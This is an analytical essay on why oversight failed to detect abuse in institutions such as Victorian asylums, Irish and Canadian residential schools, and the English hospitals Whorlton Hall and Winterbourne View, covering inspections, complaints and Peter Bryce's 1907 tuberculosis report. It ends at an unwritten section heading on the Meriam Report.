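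The Department had stronger powers than the Commissioners in Lunacy. From 1941 it could remove a school's manager, but it used or threatened to use this power at most a handful of times. In extracts collected in Industrial Memories' *Explore the Ryan Report*, the inquiry calls the inspections too few and too limited in scope, and blames the Department's deference to the religious orders that ran the schools. It adds that officials knew of many of the abuses, so weak inspection can't be the whole explanation.

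The public knew less than the officials, because the Department did not publish its inspectors' reports. The inquiry thought greater openness would probably have reduced the abuse. A parent, a journalist or a member of parliament who learned that Artane had gone three years without a visit could at least have asked why.

### Whorlton Hall

England has since given its inspectors many of the powers that these earlier systems lacked or did not use. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) registers, inspects and rates hospitals and care homes, and can cancel their registration. It also has a legal duty to publish its assessments, as CQC (2025) explained in a statement to a public inquiry.

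Whorlton Hall was a 17-bed private hospital in County Durham for adults with intellectual disabilities or autism. On 22 May 2019, the BBC's Panorama broadcast undercover footage of support workers taunting, intimidating and restraining patients, eight years after a similar exposure at another hospital, Winterbourne View. Whorlton Hall closed, and prosecutors brought 27 charges against nine staff members. Four years after the broadcast, a court found four support workers guilty of ill-treatment, according to the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *Whorlton Hall trial concludes*.

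CQC inspected the hospital seven times between 2015 and 2019, and official agencies of all kinds visited at least 100 times in the year before the exposure, according to BBC News' *Whorlton Hall abuse*. CQC's inspectors went there in March 2018 because whistleblowers had raised concerns. They found that some staff worked 24-hour shifts and that agency staff lacked proper training, and they ordered the company to address these problems. Patients told the inspectors they felt safe. Outside health professionals who treated the patients raised no concerns either. In its *Statement on Panorama*, CQC apologised and acknowledged that it had missed what was really going on.

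CQC then commissioned Glynis Murphy, a clinical psychologist, to find out why. According to CQC (2020), she concluded that CQC had followed its procedures at Whorlton Hall. BBC News reported her findings about the staff. A small clique had worked there for years and deliberately misled inspectors. Managers twice moved two supposed ringleaders to other services for some months, and the people Murphy interviewed said the hospital improved while the two were away. Both times the company let them come back, apparently because it did not have enough grounds to dismiss them. There were also suggestions that staff had pressed residents to withdraw complaints.

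Colleagues of the two people concerned could therefore see a difference that seven inspections had not revealed. Murphy thought that cameras and unannounced evening and weekend visits might have helped. The Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *CQC Releases Independent Review into Whorlton Hall by Prof. Glynis Murphy* lists her other suggestions, including long interviews with residents and their families, and interviews with short-term staff who had since left. Former staff are a sensible choice because they have seen the ward on ordinary days and no longer depend on the people they would be describing.

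CQC also never published a 2015 draft report by one of its inspectors, Barry Stanley-Wilkinson, which concluded that the hospital required improvement because it had too few staff, trained them too little and did not follow patients' care plans. The following year, CQC rated the hospital "good". Managers had thought the draft was poorly supported by evidence, but a later independent review, which CQC published, found that they were wrong not to publish it. As the BBC describes it, the draft was about staffing and care plans, so publishing it might not have exposed the abuse, though it would have given inspectors a reason to look more closely.

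Outside agencies relied on the hospital company for much of what they knew. Durham Safeguarding Adults Partnership's *Safeguarding Adults Review on Whorlton Hall* (2022) found that when somebody alleged that a group of staff was abusive, CQC or the local council usually asked the company to investigate first. No national standards existed for such investigations. Few patients had a social worker or advocate who knew them well and had their trust, so the council had to depend on the company as a key source of information about allegations against the company's own staff. The review concluded that patients had only "an illusion of advocacy". The council kept making the same enquiries and telling providers to do what they should already have been doing, with little lasting effect.

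CQC changed how it inspected such hospitals after Whorlton Hall. Between 2019 and 2020, the share of inpatient services for people with intellectual disabilities or autism that it rated "inadequate" rose from 4 to 13 percent. Inspectors had probably been passing a fair number of places that they would now fail. Some hospitals may have become worse in that year, but probably not enough to explain a threefold rise.

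### Separating the causes

England's schools are a further test, because inspectors there had several things that inspectors elsewhere lacked. The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA) examined schools that had passed inspection before abuse came to light. At Hillside First School, a teacher named Nigel Leat was sexually abusing young girls when Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, visited in 2006 and again in January 2009. In 2006 the inspectors rated care and guidance "outstanding". In 2009, when one of the girls he abused was in his class, they wrote that pupils felt "exceptionally safe and secure".

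Hillside was also an ordinary day school, and the children went home every afternoon. As noted earlier, parents of day pupils can see bruises and hunger that a boarding school could hide. They are less likely to notice sexual abuse, which leaves fewer visible signs and which young children may not know how to describe. Inspectors can therefore miss abuse even without the added difficulty of custody.

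Infrequent visits, the cause officials name most readily, clearly mattered at Prestwich and Artane, but they don't explain the failure at Whorlton Hall, where officials visited about twice a week on average. The length of a visit may matter more than the number. Amanda Spielman, then head of Ofsted, told the inquiry about an experienced colleague's rule of thumb that a school can hide a great deal for one day, finds it harder on the second, and can hardly conceal serious behaviour problems by the third. This is one inspector's impression, and it concerns unruly pupils rather than abusive staff. But the 2009 inspection at Hillside lasted a single day, and an Ofsted official accepted that inspectors with so little time would have relied heavily on the school's self-evaluation.

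Advance notice helps a school or hospital hide whatever it can tidy away in a few hours. IICSA found that the English inspectorates could still visit private schools without notice only when the education department asked them to. Unannounced visits take little extra effort and are worth making, but a clique of staff who have worked together for years can behave well while an inspector is in the room, even if the visit is a surprise.

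The value of private conversations with inspectors is harder to judge. From 2009 Ofsted had to give pupils, parents and staff the chance to speak to inspectors without the head teacher present, which is much more than Bethlem's patients had. But a retired inspector told IICSA that schools had coached children not to tell inspectors what was going on. The patients at Whorlton Hall told inspectors they felt safe, but they were in the care of the same staff that night. Even people who speak privately may fear what will happen after the inspector leaves. Private conversation can still help, as it did in 1969, when a boy at an Irish school approached a visiting inspector and told him about sexual abuse, and the inspector believed him.

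Enforcement powers made little difference until inspectors knew about the abuse. CQC had these powers throughout and used them in 2019, when it inspected Whorlton Hall because of the film. CQC (2019) rated it "inadequate", although a police investigation prevented inspectors from speaking to patients. The Commissioners in Lunacy, by contrast, knew about Belle Vue House but could not act.

An inspector can visit often, without notice and with full legal powers, and still check only what is visible and depend on the manager, so these look like the deeper problems. At Hillside the inspectors checked that the safeguarding procedures met government requirements. The previous May, five members of staff had raised concerns about Leat's favouritism towards a pupil. Ofsted did not notice that the leaders who handled those reports either did not understand the guidance or were unwilling to follow it.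 At the Purcell School in 2009, the chair of governors played down concerns about the head teacher, and the inspector believed him. Her report described the staff who had alerted the local authority as a small group undermining the head and the school.

The inspectors at Chetham's School of Music in 2013 did better. The head teacher at first failed to tell them that police had arrested a member of staff a few weeks earlier for sexual offences against a pupil, but they pressed her on it because the local authority had already told them. Like the commissioners who summoned witnesses at Bethlem, they had information that the head of the institution had not supplied. The BBC's film and Dr. McCabe's weight records also provided such information. Most of the time, though, inspectors do not receive it. Before an inspection, the inspectorate for many private schools routinely emailed the local official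 who handles allegations against school staff. In 2019 about 40 percent of these emails got a reply, rising only to 45 percent by early 2020.

These cases are a biased sample, since governments hold inquiries into inspections that failed, and nobody investigates a ward where an attendant refrained from abusing a patient because an inspector might visit. We therefore don't know how much abuse inspection prevents, and we can't estimate it from these records. Inspectors have also made it hard to learn from their mistakes. In 2009 Ofsted kept its notes for only three months after an inspection, so IICSA could not find out what the Hillside inspectors had looked at. Since 2015 Ofsted has kept most of its notes for six years.

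The inquiry's final report proposed a new child protection authority with the power to inspect any institution it thought necessary. The report warned that the existing system may "lead to false assurances about children's safety" (quoted in Schools Week's *Inspectors gave clean bill of health to schools*). Murphy's second review, which CQC published in December 2020, recommended that CQC not rate any service "good" if it frequently restrained or secluded people, and that CQC try out a tool for measuring residents' quality of life.

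Progress since then has been poor, judging by the number of inspections. CQC carried out 6,700 inspections and assessments in 2023, down from 15,800 in 2019, according to figures from Penny Dash's *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission* (2024), cited in Narkiewicz's *Regulatory reset*. The pandemic interrupted inspections in between, but a review published by CQC (2024) blamed failed reforms to its organisation, computer system and method of assessment. It also found that some providers had gone several years without a new inspection.

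The health department has also consulted on having CQC notified whenever staff in mental health units use restraint, segregation or seclusion, and has published its response, according to Mersey Care's *CQC news updates*. Notifications would give inspectors a running count between visits, which neither the Commissioners in Lunacy nor the Irish Department had. The units themselves would supply them, just as American nursing homes report their own residents' falls.

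## What happened when people in care complained or tried to leave?

Patients, pupils and their families often complained, and many people ran away. But a complaint usually had to pass through the staff it was about. Asylum doctors read patients' letters and decided which to post. The historian Allan Beveridge studied more than a thousand letters that patients at the Royal Edinburgh Asylum wrote between 1873 and 1908, many of which survive because the doctors kept them in the hospital's files. The doctors had a medical reason to read the letters, since a patient's writing could show how ill he was, so a letter about a rough attendant could end up as a clinical document.

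By 1890, English law required asylum managers to forward patients' letters to the Commissioners in Lunacy and a few other officials unopened, but managers could still hold back most other letters. In some Canadian residential schools, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia, pupils could not use their first language even in letters home. Teachers could easily check letters written in English, which some parents could not read.

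### Former patients as campaigners

In 1860 Elizabeth Packard's husband, a Calvinist minister in Illinois, had her committed to the state asylum at Jacksonville after she disputed his theology. Illinois law let a husband commit his wife without the evidence of insanity that other cases required. The superintendent, Andrew McFarland, at first gave her a comfortable ward. After she handed him a written rebuke about the treatment of other patients, he moved her to a ward for the most disturbed. She spent three years in the asylum and kept notes in secret. In January 1864, some months after her release, a jury found her sane after seven minutes of deliberation.

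Packard published her story and lobbied state legislatures for decades. In 1867 Illinois introduced jury trials before committal, and a legislative committee that investigated Jacksonville recommended McFarland's dismissal, but the trustees backed him and he stayed. In 1872 Iowa passed a law she had campaigned for, which protected patients' letters from censorship and set up a visiting committee with at least one woman on it. Asylum doctors objected that a public trial treated a sick person like a criminal, which was a fair point against the jury law but not the postal one. Packard had already told McFarland much of what she told the legislators, but by the time she addressed the legislators she was free and a jury had found her sane.

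In Britain, John Perceval, a prime minister's son who had spent three years in private asylums, founded the Alleged Lunatics' Friend Society in 1845 with other former patients and their supporters. It gave patients legal advice and took up at least seventy cases over the next twenty years or so. In 1846 *The Times* doubted that such a society could accomplish anything, and hinted that some of its promoters were looking after themselves. Perceval replied that "men are worthy of confidence in the province of their own experience".

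The Society had some successes. After patients at Bethlem asked for its help, the Society persuaded the Home Secretary to let the Commissioners in Lunacy investigate the hospital. In 1857 Charles Verity, a patient at Northampton, contacted Perceval about abuses in the ward for unruly patients. The Commissioners reported the next year that the charges of cruelty against attendants were proved and that the asylum had dismissed the culprits. A patient's complaint could succeed if it reached someone outside who was willing to press it.

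However, the Society probably never had more than sixty members, and they paid for everything themselves. It also struggled to prove its claims. At a parliamentary inquiry that the Society had petitioned for, a questioner asked its solicitor, Gilbert Bolden, whether he could produce a medical certificate that somebody had falsified in copying. Bolden said he could not, because the only certificates anyone could see were copies from the Commissioners. *Proposed Legislation in Lunacy*, an article in a Victorian medical journal, cited the exchange to show where arguing from mere suspicion leads. Bolden may have had no case, but he could not have found an altered copy without seeing the original. The committee made several recommendations in 1860, but Parliament did not carry them out, and the Society faded away within a few years.

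### Parents and runaways

An asylum patient could not leave until someone with the authority to discharge her agreed. Under English law, however, a patient who escaped and stayed free for fourteen days could not be taken back without fresh certificates. Children in the Canadian schools had no such rule, but their parents could petition the government or keep them at home.

Parents who acted together sometimes won. In 1902 the Presbyterian church accepted the conditions that Ojibwe families at Shoal Lake, near the Ontario-Manitoba border, set for sending their children to a new boarding school. Staff were not to baptise children without their parents' consent or give the small ones heavy work. After a pupil died in 1922 at the school in Kitamaat, on the British Columbia coast, families kept the other children out until the principal signed a promise to feed, clothe and look after them properly.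 Parents also had some success in court. In 1914 a father successfully sued the principal of the Mohawk Institute after the school had locked his daughter in a cell for three days on a "water diet".

These cases support Hirschman's theory, since the schools needed pupils and gave way when parents threatened to withhold them. But the evidence is limited. A principal could sign a promise of more food and not keep it, and parents at home could not easily check. We also can't tell from a few successes how often parents tried and failed.

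Petitions without a threat behind them had less effect, and open opposition could be punished. In 1897 the government removed a headman on the White Bear reserve, in what is now Saskatchewan, for speaking against the residential schools. After 1920 officials could also take legal action against a boycott. When 75 children from the Blood reserve in Alberta were missing from school in October 1927, the government's local agent threatened their parents with prosecution. From 1945, if parents did not send their children to school, officials could withhold the new family allowance, a monthly payment for each child, which poor families needed for food.

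Distance made it even harder for children to leave, and hard for parents to visit. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *Honoring the Truth* recounts that Larry Beardy travelled 1,200 kilometres by train from Churchill to the school at Dauphin. The younger children began crying when they realised they were leaving their parents, and children who boarded at later stops cried too. Parents in Churchill could not easily visit the school to check whether a child had lost weight.

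Children ran away anyway, and at least 33 of them died, most from exposure. Duncan Sticks froze to death in 1902 after running away from the school at Williams Lake in British Columbia. At the inquest, other pupils described beatings and bad food, which staff denied. The school stayed open until 1981.

School staff generally treated running away as misbehaviour. They sent police or employees after the children and often beat them or cropped their hair when they came back. Some children probably ran away because they were homesick rather than because they were treated cruelly, and one case is not enough to tell which. A department could have learned more by comparing the number of runaways across schools. Homesickness should produce some runaways everywhere, so a school with many more than the others probably had something else wrong with it.

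### How much should one complaint count?

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer's prejudice makes him give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Her main example comes from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury in Alabama disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man accused of rape, despite strong evidence that he is innocent. Fricker did not count honest mistakes about a speaker's credibility as injustices. She also observed that prejudice can operate before anyone speaks, since people don't ask for the opinion of someone they wouldn't believe.

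Discounted testimony is a broader idea that covers any report given less weight because of who makes it, whether from prejudice or after careful thought. Some discounting is reasonable, so the question is how much.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 wards are abusive. Patients complain on 80 percent of the abusive wards and on 10 percent of the others, where the complaints come from misunderstanding, illness or malice. That makes 40 abusive wards with a complaint and 95 others, so about 30 percent of the wards with a complaint are abusive. Most complaints in this example are therefore unfounded, but a single one still makes abuse about six times as likely, which is surely enough to justify an investigation.

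Now suppose the officials believe that these patients complain just as often when nothing is wrong. They expect 40 complaints from the abusive wards and 760 from the others. Since 40 out of 800 is 5 percent, a complaint leaves their estimate of the chance of abuse unchanged. On that assumption, no number of complaints would change their minds.

| Abusive wards with a complaint | Other wards with a complaint | Chance of abuse after a complaint | Chance of abuse if nobody complains |
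|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 30% | 1% |
| 80% | 80%, as officials assume | 5% | 5% |
| 10%, because staff punish complaints | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The last row is the most troubling. If staff punish people for complaining, patients on an abusive ward may complain no more often than patients elsewhere. Neither a complaint nor silence would then help officials tell whether a ward is abusive, and officials who ignore complaints would be reasoning correctly from the evidence they have. The assurances that inspectors heard at Whorlton Hall may have been just as uninformative.

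With the first row's figures, a second complaint from someone who reached the same view independently would raise the chance of abuse from 30 to 77 percent, and a third to 96 percent. The true increase would be smaller because patients talk to one another, so their complaints are rarely independent. Officials miss the increase entirely if they open a new file for each complaint and start again at 5 percent.

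Canice Prendergast's economics paper "The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency" (2003) gives a reason why even a sensible agency might ignore complaints. In his model, a superior can't watch every decision an official makes, so he relies on clients to complain about the bad ones. This works when the client and the superior want the same thing. When they don't, an official can avoid complaints by giving the client whatever he asks for, even when he shouldn't have it. A claimant who receives money he isn't entitled to, for example, won't complain. Prendergast argued that society tends to use bureaucracies in just those cases where it doesn't trust clients to choose for themselves. Their managers may then do best to discount complaints, and will ignore some legitimate ones as a result.

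His argument fits decisions about discharge quite well. A superintendent whose trustees punished him for every patient who wanted to go home might release people who were in danger. The argument fits complaints about beatings badly, since trustees and patients both claimed to oppose beatings. Institutions seem to have extended their distrust of patients who asked to leave to patients who reported beatings. An official could reasonably doubt a patient who said he was well enough to leave and still take seriously his claim that an attendant had hit him.

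### Winterbourne View

Winterbourne View was a private hospital near Bristol for adults with learning disabilities and autism. The company Castlebeck opened it in December 2006 with 24 beds. Most of its patients were held under the Mental Health Act and were not free to leave. The National Health Service (NHS) paid for most of the places, at an average of £3,500 a week. The fullest account is *Winterbourne View Hospital* (Flynn, 2012), a review that the local board for protecting vulnerable adults commissioned after a BBC film exposed the abuse. According to the review, Castlebeck was not short of money, unlike the old long-stay hospitals, although its accounts did not make clear how much of the money reached the hospital.

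The patients' links with the outside weakened over time. Relatives could at first visit patients in their rooms, but later had to meet them in a visitors' lounge. Some NHS bodies paid for independent advocates, but the hospital controlled who saw them. In 2008 an official who monitored the treatment of detained patients asked the company to respond to evidence of harmful restraint, but it did not. The review found no evidence that anyone had dealt with the patients' written complaints in 2009.

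When patients made allegations, people dismissed them as the result of mental incapacity, mental illness or a wish to leave. At least one of these applied to almost every patient, so people could dismiss almost any allegation this way. These reasons also didn't show that an allegation was false. For example, a patient whom staff were assaulting would want to leave even more than one who was homesick.

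One former patient, called Tom in the review, went to Winterbourne View for assessment after an overdose. Two uniformed men drove him there in a security van with darkened windows, and the hospital told his family not to visit for a month. He tried to run back to them, so the hospital detained him for treatment, and he lost the legal right to leave. Tom later told his family about abuse he had suffered and seen. They reported it to the manager, who suggested that Tom would say "anything" to get home.

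Other patients' attempts to escape had no more effect. Flynn found that nobody treated running away, relatives' worries, requests to be moved or worsening self-injury as signs that the service was failing. The police acknowledged that they may have relied too much on what the hospital told them, particularly about patients who ran away. The review suggests that the patients' anger and attempts to leave can be understood as responses to violence, including violence from staff. The hospital took this behaviour as confirmation that they needed to be there.

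The outside agencies each had part of the evidence. Between January 2008 and May 2011 the council received 40 safeguarding alerts (formal warnings that a vulnerable adult may be at risk) about the hospital and treated them as separate cases. The police had 29 contacts with the hospital, and nine of the reported incidents involved staff harming patients. One led to a successful prosecution before the film, and another member of staff had seen that assault. Patients also went to hospital emergency departments 78 times, mostly for epileptic seizures, injuries and self-harm. The doctors there had no system to alert them to earlier visits. Many of these events probably had innocent explanations, since some patients were seriously ill and some assaulted staff. But no one had to decide whether all of them did, because no one added them up.

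A senior nurse's warning was hardly more effective than the patients' complaints, although nobody could attribute his account to a disability. On 11 October 2010 he emailed the acting manager about aggressive staff, delays in getting emergency treatment for a patient's cut arm, and the harm done by herding patients into one sitting room with nothing to do. The council received the email on 28 October and forwarded it to the regulator, CQC, on 29 November. Castlebeck's own managers also had the email.

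The council believed that the acting manager was dealing with the complaint, and CQC assumed that the company or the council was, so it stayed with the man who ran the hospital it was about. Discounted testimony can't fully explain this, because the officials seem to have found the warning credible enough to pass along.

The BBC's Panorama programme then sent a reporter to work at the hospital, and in five weeks he filmed staff tormenting and assaulting patients. The council saw a letter from the producer on 12 May 2011 and held an emergency meeting the next day. The film went out on 31 May, and Winterbourne View closed on 24 June. The nurse's email had produced no effective action in seven months. Some of the difference must be because the film showed worse things than the nurse had described, but the film also meant that nobody had to rely on a witness's word.

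In July 2011, the director of operations at the Care Quality Commission (CQC) denied that it had failed to act on the warnings about Winterbourne View (*CQC report on Winterbourne View confirms its owners failed to protect people*, 2011). She said its inspector had believed that the local safeguarding process was handling them, but conceded, "We should have contacted the whistleblower directly". She pointed out that the whistleblower, a nurse, had not known how bad the abuse was until he saw the footage. She also said that the company had misled CQC by not reporting serious incidents, and that CQC could otherwise have acted sooner.

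The last claim is doubtful. According to Flynn, neither the Care Quality Commission (CQC) nor the regulators before it had followed up the outcomes of the incidents that providers did report. In CQC's *Our role in Winterbourne View and the changes we will make* (2012), its chair acknowledged that "We did not respond as we should have" and said that CQC had apologised to the patients and their families. By then CQC had changed how it handled whistleblowers and was changing how it analysed safeguarding alerts so that it could spot trends.

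### The boy at Renmore

A complaint from someone in care could also bring quick action. The Irish boy whom an inspector believed in 1969 was a 15-year-old at Renmore, a Brothers of Charity school, and he accused a senior member of staff of abuse. According to the Irish inquiry's account, reproduced by Industrial Memories, the inspector questioned the boy, concluded that he was telling the truth, and informed his own superior, the head of the religious order in the province and the school's manager. Within days the manager reported that the Brother had admitted the abuse and gone to a psychiatric hospital.

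The inspector was an outsider who heard the boy himself and judged his story by asking questions about it, whereas the people who dealt with Tom's complaint judged it by his wish to go home. The Brother's confession then settled the matter, so we can't tell from this case what would have happened if he had denied it.

The Department of Education believed one boy, but this did little to help anyone else. The order decided where the abuser went. The Department's copy of the inspector's written report, which might have led it to believe the next boy sooner, is missing. An inspector last saw it there in 1989, and the Department says it can't establish how or when it was lost. A file on a teacher at St Joseph's in Cabra, who drew numerous complaints between 1980 and 1985, is also missing.

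### New Zealand's complaints procedures

New Zealand's Abuse in Care Royal Commission of Inquiry, which investigated abuse in state and church care, examined complaints across the whole country and heard from over 2,300 survivors. Its *Summary of key findings* gives a best estimate of up to 200,000 people abused in care between 1950 and 1999, but warns that poor records make a precise figure impossible. The commission studied a selection of institutions and allows that many others may have kept people safe.

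For most of that period, many people in care had no formal way to complain. The chapter *Complaints processes were absent or easily undermined* reports that nobody in care had a legal right to a complaints process before 1986. In mental hospitals the main channel was the district inspector, an independent official who was supposed to hear patients' concerns. The country had two inspectors in the 1960s and 27 by 1997, but many patients didn't know they existed. Children in state care were supposed to tell their social workers, but some social workers did not visit. At Gloriavale, a closed Christian community, written policy from 1989 to 2002 prevented members from reporting crimes to the police.

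Legal rights did not always lead to working complaints procedures. In 1989 New Zealand's Human Rights Commission found that very few state residences for children had the formal grievance procedures that the law required. When Kelston School for the Deaf adopted a complaints policy in 1994, the first of its nine stated purposes was to ensure that minor concerns did not put staff "under undue stress". Such a policy may reasonably aim to protect staff from unfair accusations, but listing this purpose first gave deaf children reason to think the procedure favoured staff.

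The commission's *Key findings* reports "consistent failures to believe people in care" who complained, and attributes them to racism and to prejudice against disabled people. This is close to Fricker's testimonial injustice. The commission's *Conclusion on the care settings and people responsible for care* says staff sometimes called complainants liars and troublemakers, but it also describes leaders who moved accused staff to other institutions, made confidential settlements with them, or gave them good references. A manager who writes a reference to help an abuser move on may well believe the complaint and want the problem gone, so disbelief doesn't explain his response.

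The commission's chapter *Safeguarding people in care* records that survivors also described problems with complaints processes after 1999. Frances Ruwhiu spent her childhood and early adulthood in foster homes and psychiatric institutions. In July 2026, almost two years after the final report, she said that survivors were still waiting for many of the changes they had been promised, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Abuse in care survivor Frances Ruwhiu* (2026).

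## Did the people in charge know about the harm?

In 1907, the Canadian government received a clear report of harm from Peter Bryce, chief medical officer of the Department of Indian Affairs. Bryce had been secretary of Ontario's board of health for 22 years and president of the American Public Health Association, so nobody could dismiss him as deluded, as they might a patient, or as a liar, as they might a child. The response to his report is a strong test of the idea that harm persisted for lack of feedback, because if that idea were right, the report should have ended the harm.

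### What Bryce reported

Bryce's *Report on the Indian Schools of Manitoba and the North-West Territories* (1907) described 35 industrial and boarding schools he had inspected between March and May of that year. With two or three exceptions, nobody had made a serious attempt to ventilate the dormitories. Staff kept double windows on for at least seven months of the year to save fuel, and the children, some of whom had tuberculosis, spent some ten hours a night in these rooms. Bryce wrote that he was often surprised the results "were not even worse".

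He left each principal a list of questions about past and present pupils and told them to send the answers to him in Ottawa. By June, 15 of the schools had replied. They had been open for 14 years on average, and they reported on 1,537 pupils, of whom 7 percent were sick and 24 percent were dead. Where principals gave a cause of death, it was almost always tuberculosis.

Bryce warned readers about the "defective way in which the returns have been made". Some principals reported on everyone who had ever attended, as far as they could find out, while others reported only on those who had left. Emmanuel College at Prince Albert could not account for 22 of its pupils. Nobody knows whether the twenty schools that did not reply were better or worse than the rest.

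The File Hills school in Saskatchewan sent the fullest answer. Of the 31 pupils it had discharged, nine had died at the school, six more had died with no record of their health when they left, and seven had died within three years of going home. That makes 22 deaths, but Bryce's table lists 21 and gives the share who died as 69 percent. Fifteen years later he put it at 75 percent. Whichever figure is right, most of the pupils had died, and only nine of the 31 were alive and in good health.

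Bryce also asked what condition each child had been in on arrival. Principals either left the question blank or answered "good". He doubted that they had looked closely, and he thought the grant was one reason. The government paid this grant for each pupil up to an authorised number, which almost every school had trouble reaching. A western boarding school received at most $72 a year for a child, whether or not the child had tuberculosis. If it had room for fifty and enrolled forty, it received up to $720 less each year but still had to heat the building and pay the cook.

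The grant also changed the effect of parents' refusals. Attendance at the industrial schools fell from 1,018 in 1900 to 693 in 1906, and one reason Bryce gave was that parents disliked sending their children so far away. Hirschman expected a manager who loses customers to look for the fault and correct it. Some principals probably did, but a principal short of pupils could also admit sick children to make up the numbers, which made the dormitory more dangerous for everyone in it.

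### What the 24 percent means

People often misquote Bryce's best-known figure. The First Nations Child & Family Caring Society, for example, states that nearly 25 percent of pupils had died "while in residential schools". Bryce wrote only that they were dead, and many had died after they left, as at File Hills. The figure also combines schools that had been open for different lengths of time.

*Canada's Residential Schools* (2015), the report of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, calculates a death rate from Bryce's figures in its volume on missing children. It divides his total of about 369 deaths (24 percent of 1,537) by 7,245, the sum of the yearly enrolments at the fifteen schools. The result is about 51 deaths per 1,000 pupils per year. The report advises caution because the enrolment figures may be wrong and Bryce may not have heard of every death. His total also probably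 includes former pupils, who don't belong in a rate for children at school.

They had better information for Old Sun's, an Anglican school in southern Alberta, where the principal had recorded who died in school and who died afterwards.

| Old Sun's school, from its opening to 1909 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Pupils ever enrolled | 135 |
| Dead by 1909, in school or after leaving | 64 (47.4%) |
| Died while enrolled | 27 (20%) |
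| Average yearly deaths per 1,000 enrolled pupils | 46.6 |
| Yearly deaths per 1,000 Canadian children aged 5 to 14, in 1901 | 4.3 |

The yearly death rate of under 5 percent was almost eleven times the national rate, and high enough that a fifth of the pupils died before they left school, although it sounds much milder than 47 percent.

Others had reported such figures before Bryce. In 1891 the Qu'Appelle school reported that 71 of the 174 pupils it had discharged since 1884 were dead, and a 1901 study of the industrial schools counted 506 deaths among 2,752 pupils.

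### What the department did

*Hiding in Plain Sight*, by McKenzie and Carleton, reports that newspapers in Ottawa, Toronto and Victoria covered Bryce's findings within a few days in November 1907. The magazine *Saturday Night* predicted that a few people would read the report and "so the thing will drift along for another year". In February 1908 the Mohawk political organiser F. O. Loft cited Bryce in the Toronto *Globe* and argued that Indigenous people should have more control over their own children's education.

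McKenzie and Carleton believe that someone leaked Bryce's report. Piasetzki (2021), in *Everybody's Favourite Dead White Male*, disputes this, citing a departmental memo recording that every member of Parliament, the churches and the school principals received copies. If he is right, the government published the findings itself. Either way, the people who could have acted on the findings had them within the year.

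Some of those people did not accept what they read. Bryce had already met principals, teachers and even doctors who questioned or played down the danger of infection. One principal, Father George Hallam, called his ideas "new fangled" and told him not to expect palaces for children, according to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Bryce, Peter Henderson*.

In 1909 Bryce and another doctor, J. D. Lafferty, examined 243 children from eight schools in Alberta and again found tuberculosis everywhere. Bryce wanted doctors to supervise the pupils without interference from the churches, and he wanted the government to pay more. Duncan Campbell Scott, the department's superintendent of education, accepted Bryce's medical reasoning but rejected the changes it would require of the department. He called the advice "scientific" but "quite inapplicable to the system under which these schools are conducted".

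Scott did make changes. From 1911, new contracts with the churches raised the grant to boarding schools by a third to three quarters. They also required 500 cubic feet of air for each child in a dormitory, and a doctor's examination before admission "where practicable". Schools with good water, ventilation and a place to isolate the sick could earn a higher rate. The government spent $150,000 a year improving the poorer buildings until the First World War. Piasetzki puts the total budget for Indigenous education at $321,988 in 1907 and $539,145 in 1911.

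So the government did act, contrary to the common claim that nothing was done. Piasetzki says that it implemented Bryce's observations in full, which is true, on paper, of the three remedies he finds in the published report: better air, medical screening and physical exercise. But Bryce had also made recommendations that the department did not publish. He had urged the government to take over the schools completely, and he blamed the low grant for leading churches to enrol too many children and feed them too little. The department rejected the takeover, and the new contracts still paid per pupil. Open History Seminar's *Residential Schools*, a teaching reader, calls the changes "modest and ineffective", which seems about right for the long run.

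The department then stopped using Bryce. Scott became deputy minister, the department's senior official, in 1913. The next year he wrote to Bryce that another doctor was now overseeing the western schools, and declined his offer to prepare the usual medical report. The government retired Bryce in 1921, and he published his own account as a pamphlet.

In *The Story of a National Crime*, Bryce (1922) accused Scott of blocking his recommendations and wrote that disease had gone on "almost unchecked by any serious efforts" by the department. He overlooked the 1911 reforms. He also spent several pages on his pension and on the post of deputy minister of health, which he thought he deserved, and he asked for his old job back. His resentment may have weakened the pamphlet's effect.

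Piasetzki argues that Bryce's present fame as a whistleblower depends on ignoring what Bryce wanted. Bryce believed in assimilation, favoured more boarding schools, and thought Indigenous families should eventually pay part of the cost. This is a fair correction, but Piasetzki is a lawyer writing a polemic, and he makes mistakes, such as saying that nearly half the pupils at File Hills died, which leaves out the seven who died within three years of leaving.

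Bryce's plans also gave parents no say. He proposed a board of trustees with one member from each church, whom the minister would approve. Of the two men who publicly called for reform in 1907 and 1908, only Loft suggested giving the families some control.

### Deaths after the reforms

The commissioners compiled a register of every death they could trace, 3,201 in all. Deaths fell somewhat in the 1910s, rose again, and stayed high until 1948. Between 1941 and 1945, children in residential schools died at 4.9 times the rate of Canadian schoolchildren overall. The two rates were close in the 1950s, but in the 1960s the residential school rate was double the general one, though far below its earlier levels. The true figures are probably higher, since schools often sent dying children home and may not have reported their deaths.

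These comparisons don't show how many of the children died because they were at a residential school. That would require comparing pupils with Indigenous children of the same age who stayed with their families, and the commissioners' figures don't allow it. Tuberculosis was widespread on the reserves. In 1909 Bryce and Lafferty found no child awaiting admission who was free of it, and concluded that children mostly caught it at home. But the schools could still have contributed to the deaths, because most people who carry tuberculosis never fall ill unless something else weakens them, and the schools kept children hungry and crowded together.

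Later officials knew this independently of Bryce. In 1930 E. L. Stone, head of the department's medical service, called tuberculosis among First Nations the "most acute public health problem in Canada" and proposed spending an extra $100,000 a year for ten years. The government instead cut its spending on First Nations health, and in the same decade it cut the schools' grant by 15 percent.

Scott had written in an article on the history of Indian Affairs that half the children who passed through the schools "did not live to benefit from the education which they had received". He presented this as a problem of the early days.

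Officials knew the general picture, but the department was losing the means to check it. After 1915 it stopped publishing the principals' reports, which had often listed deaths. In 1918 Bryce asked for figures on deaths by age and cause, and the department's secretary replied that it was no longer receiving vital statistics. A rule of 1933 let officials destroy old school returns, and between 1936 and 1944 the department destroyed 200,000 files. Governments routinely destroy old records, so this need not have been a cover-up, but the department's later officials knew less than they could have.

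### The Meriam Report

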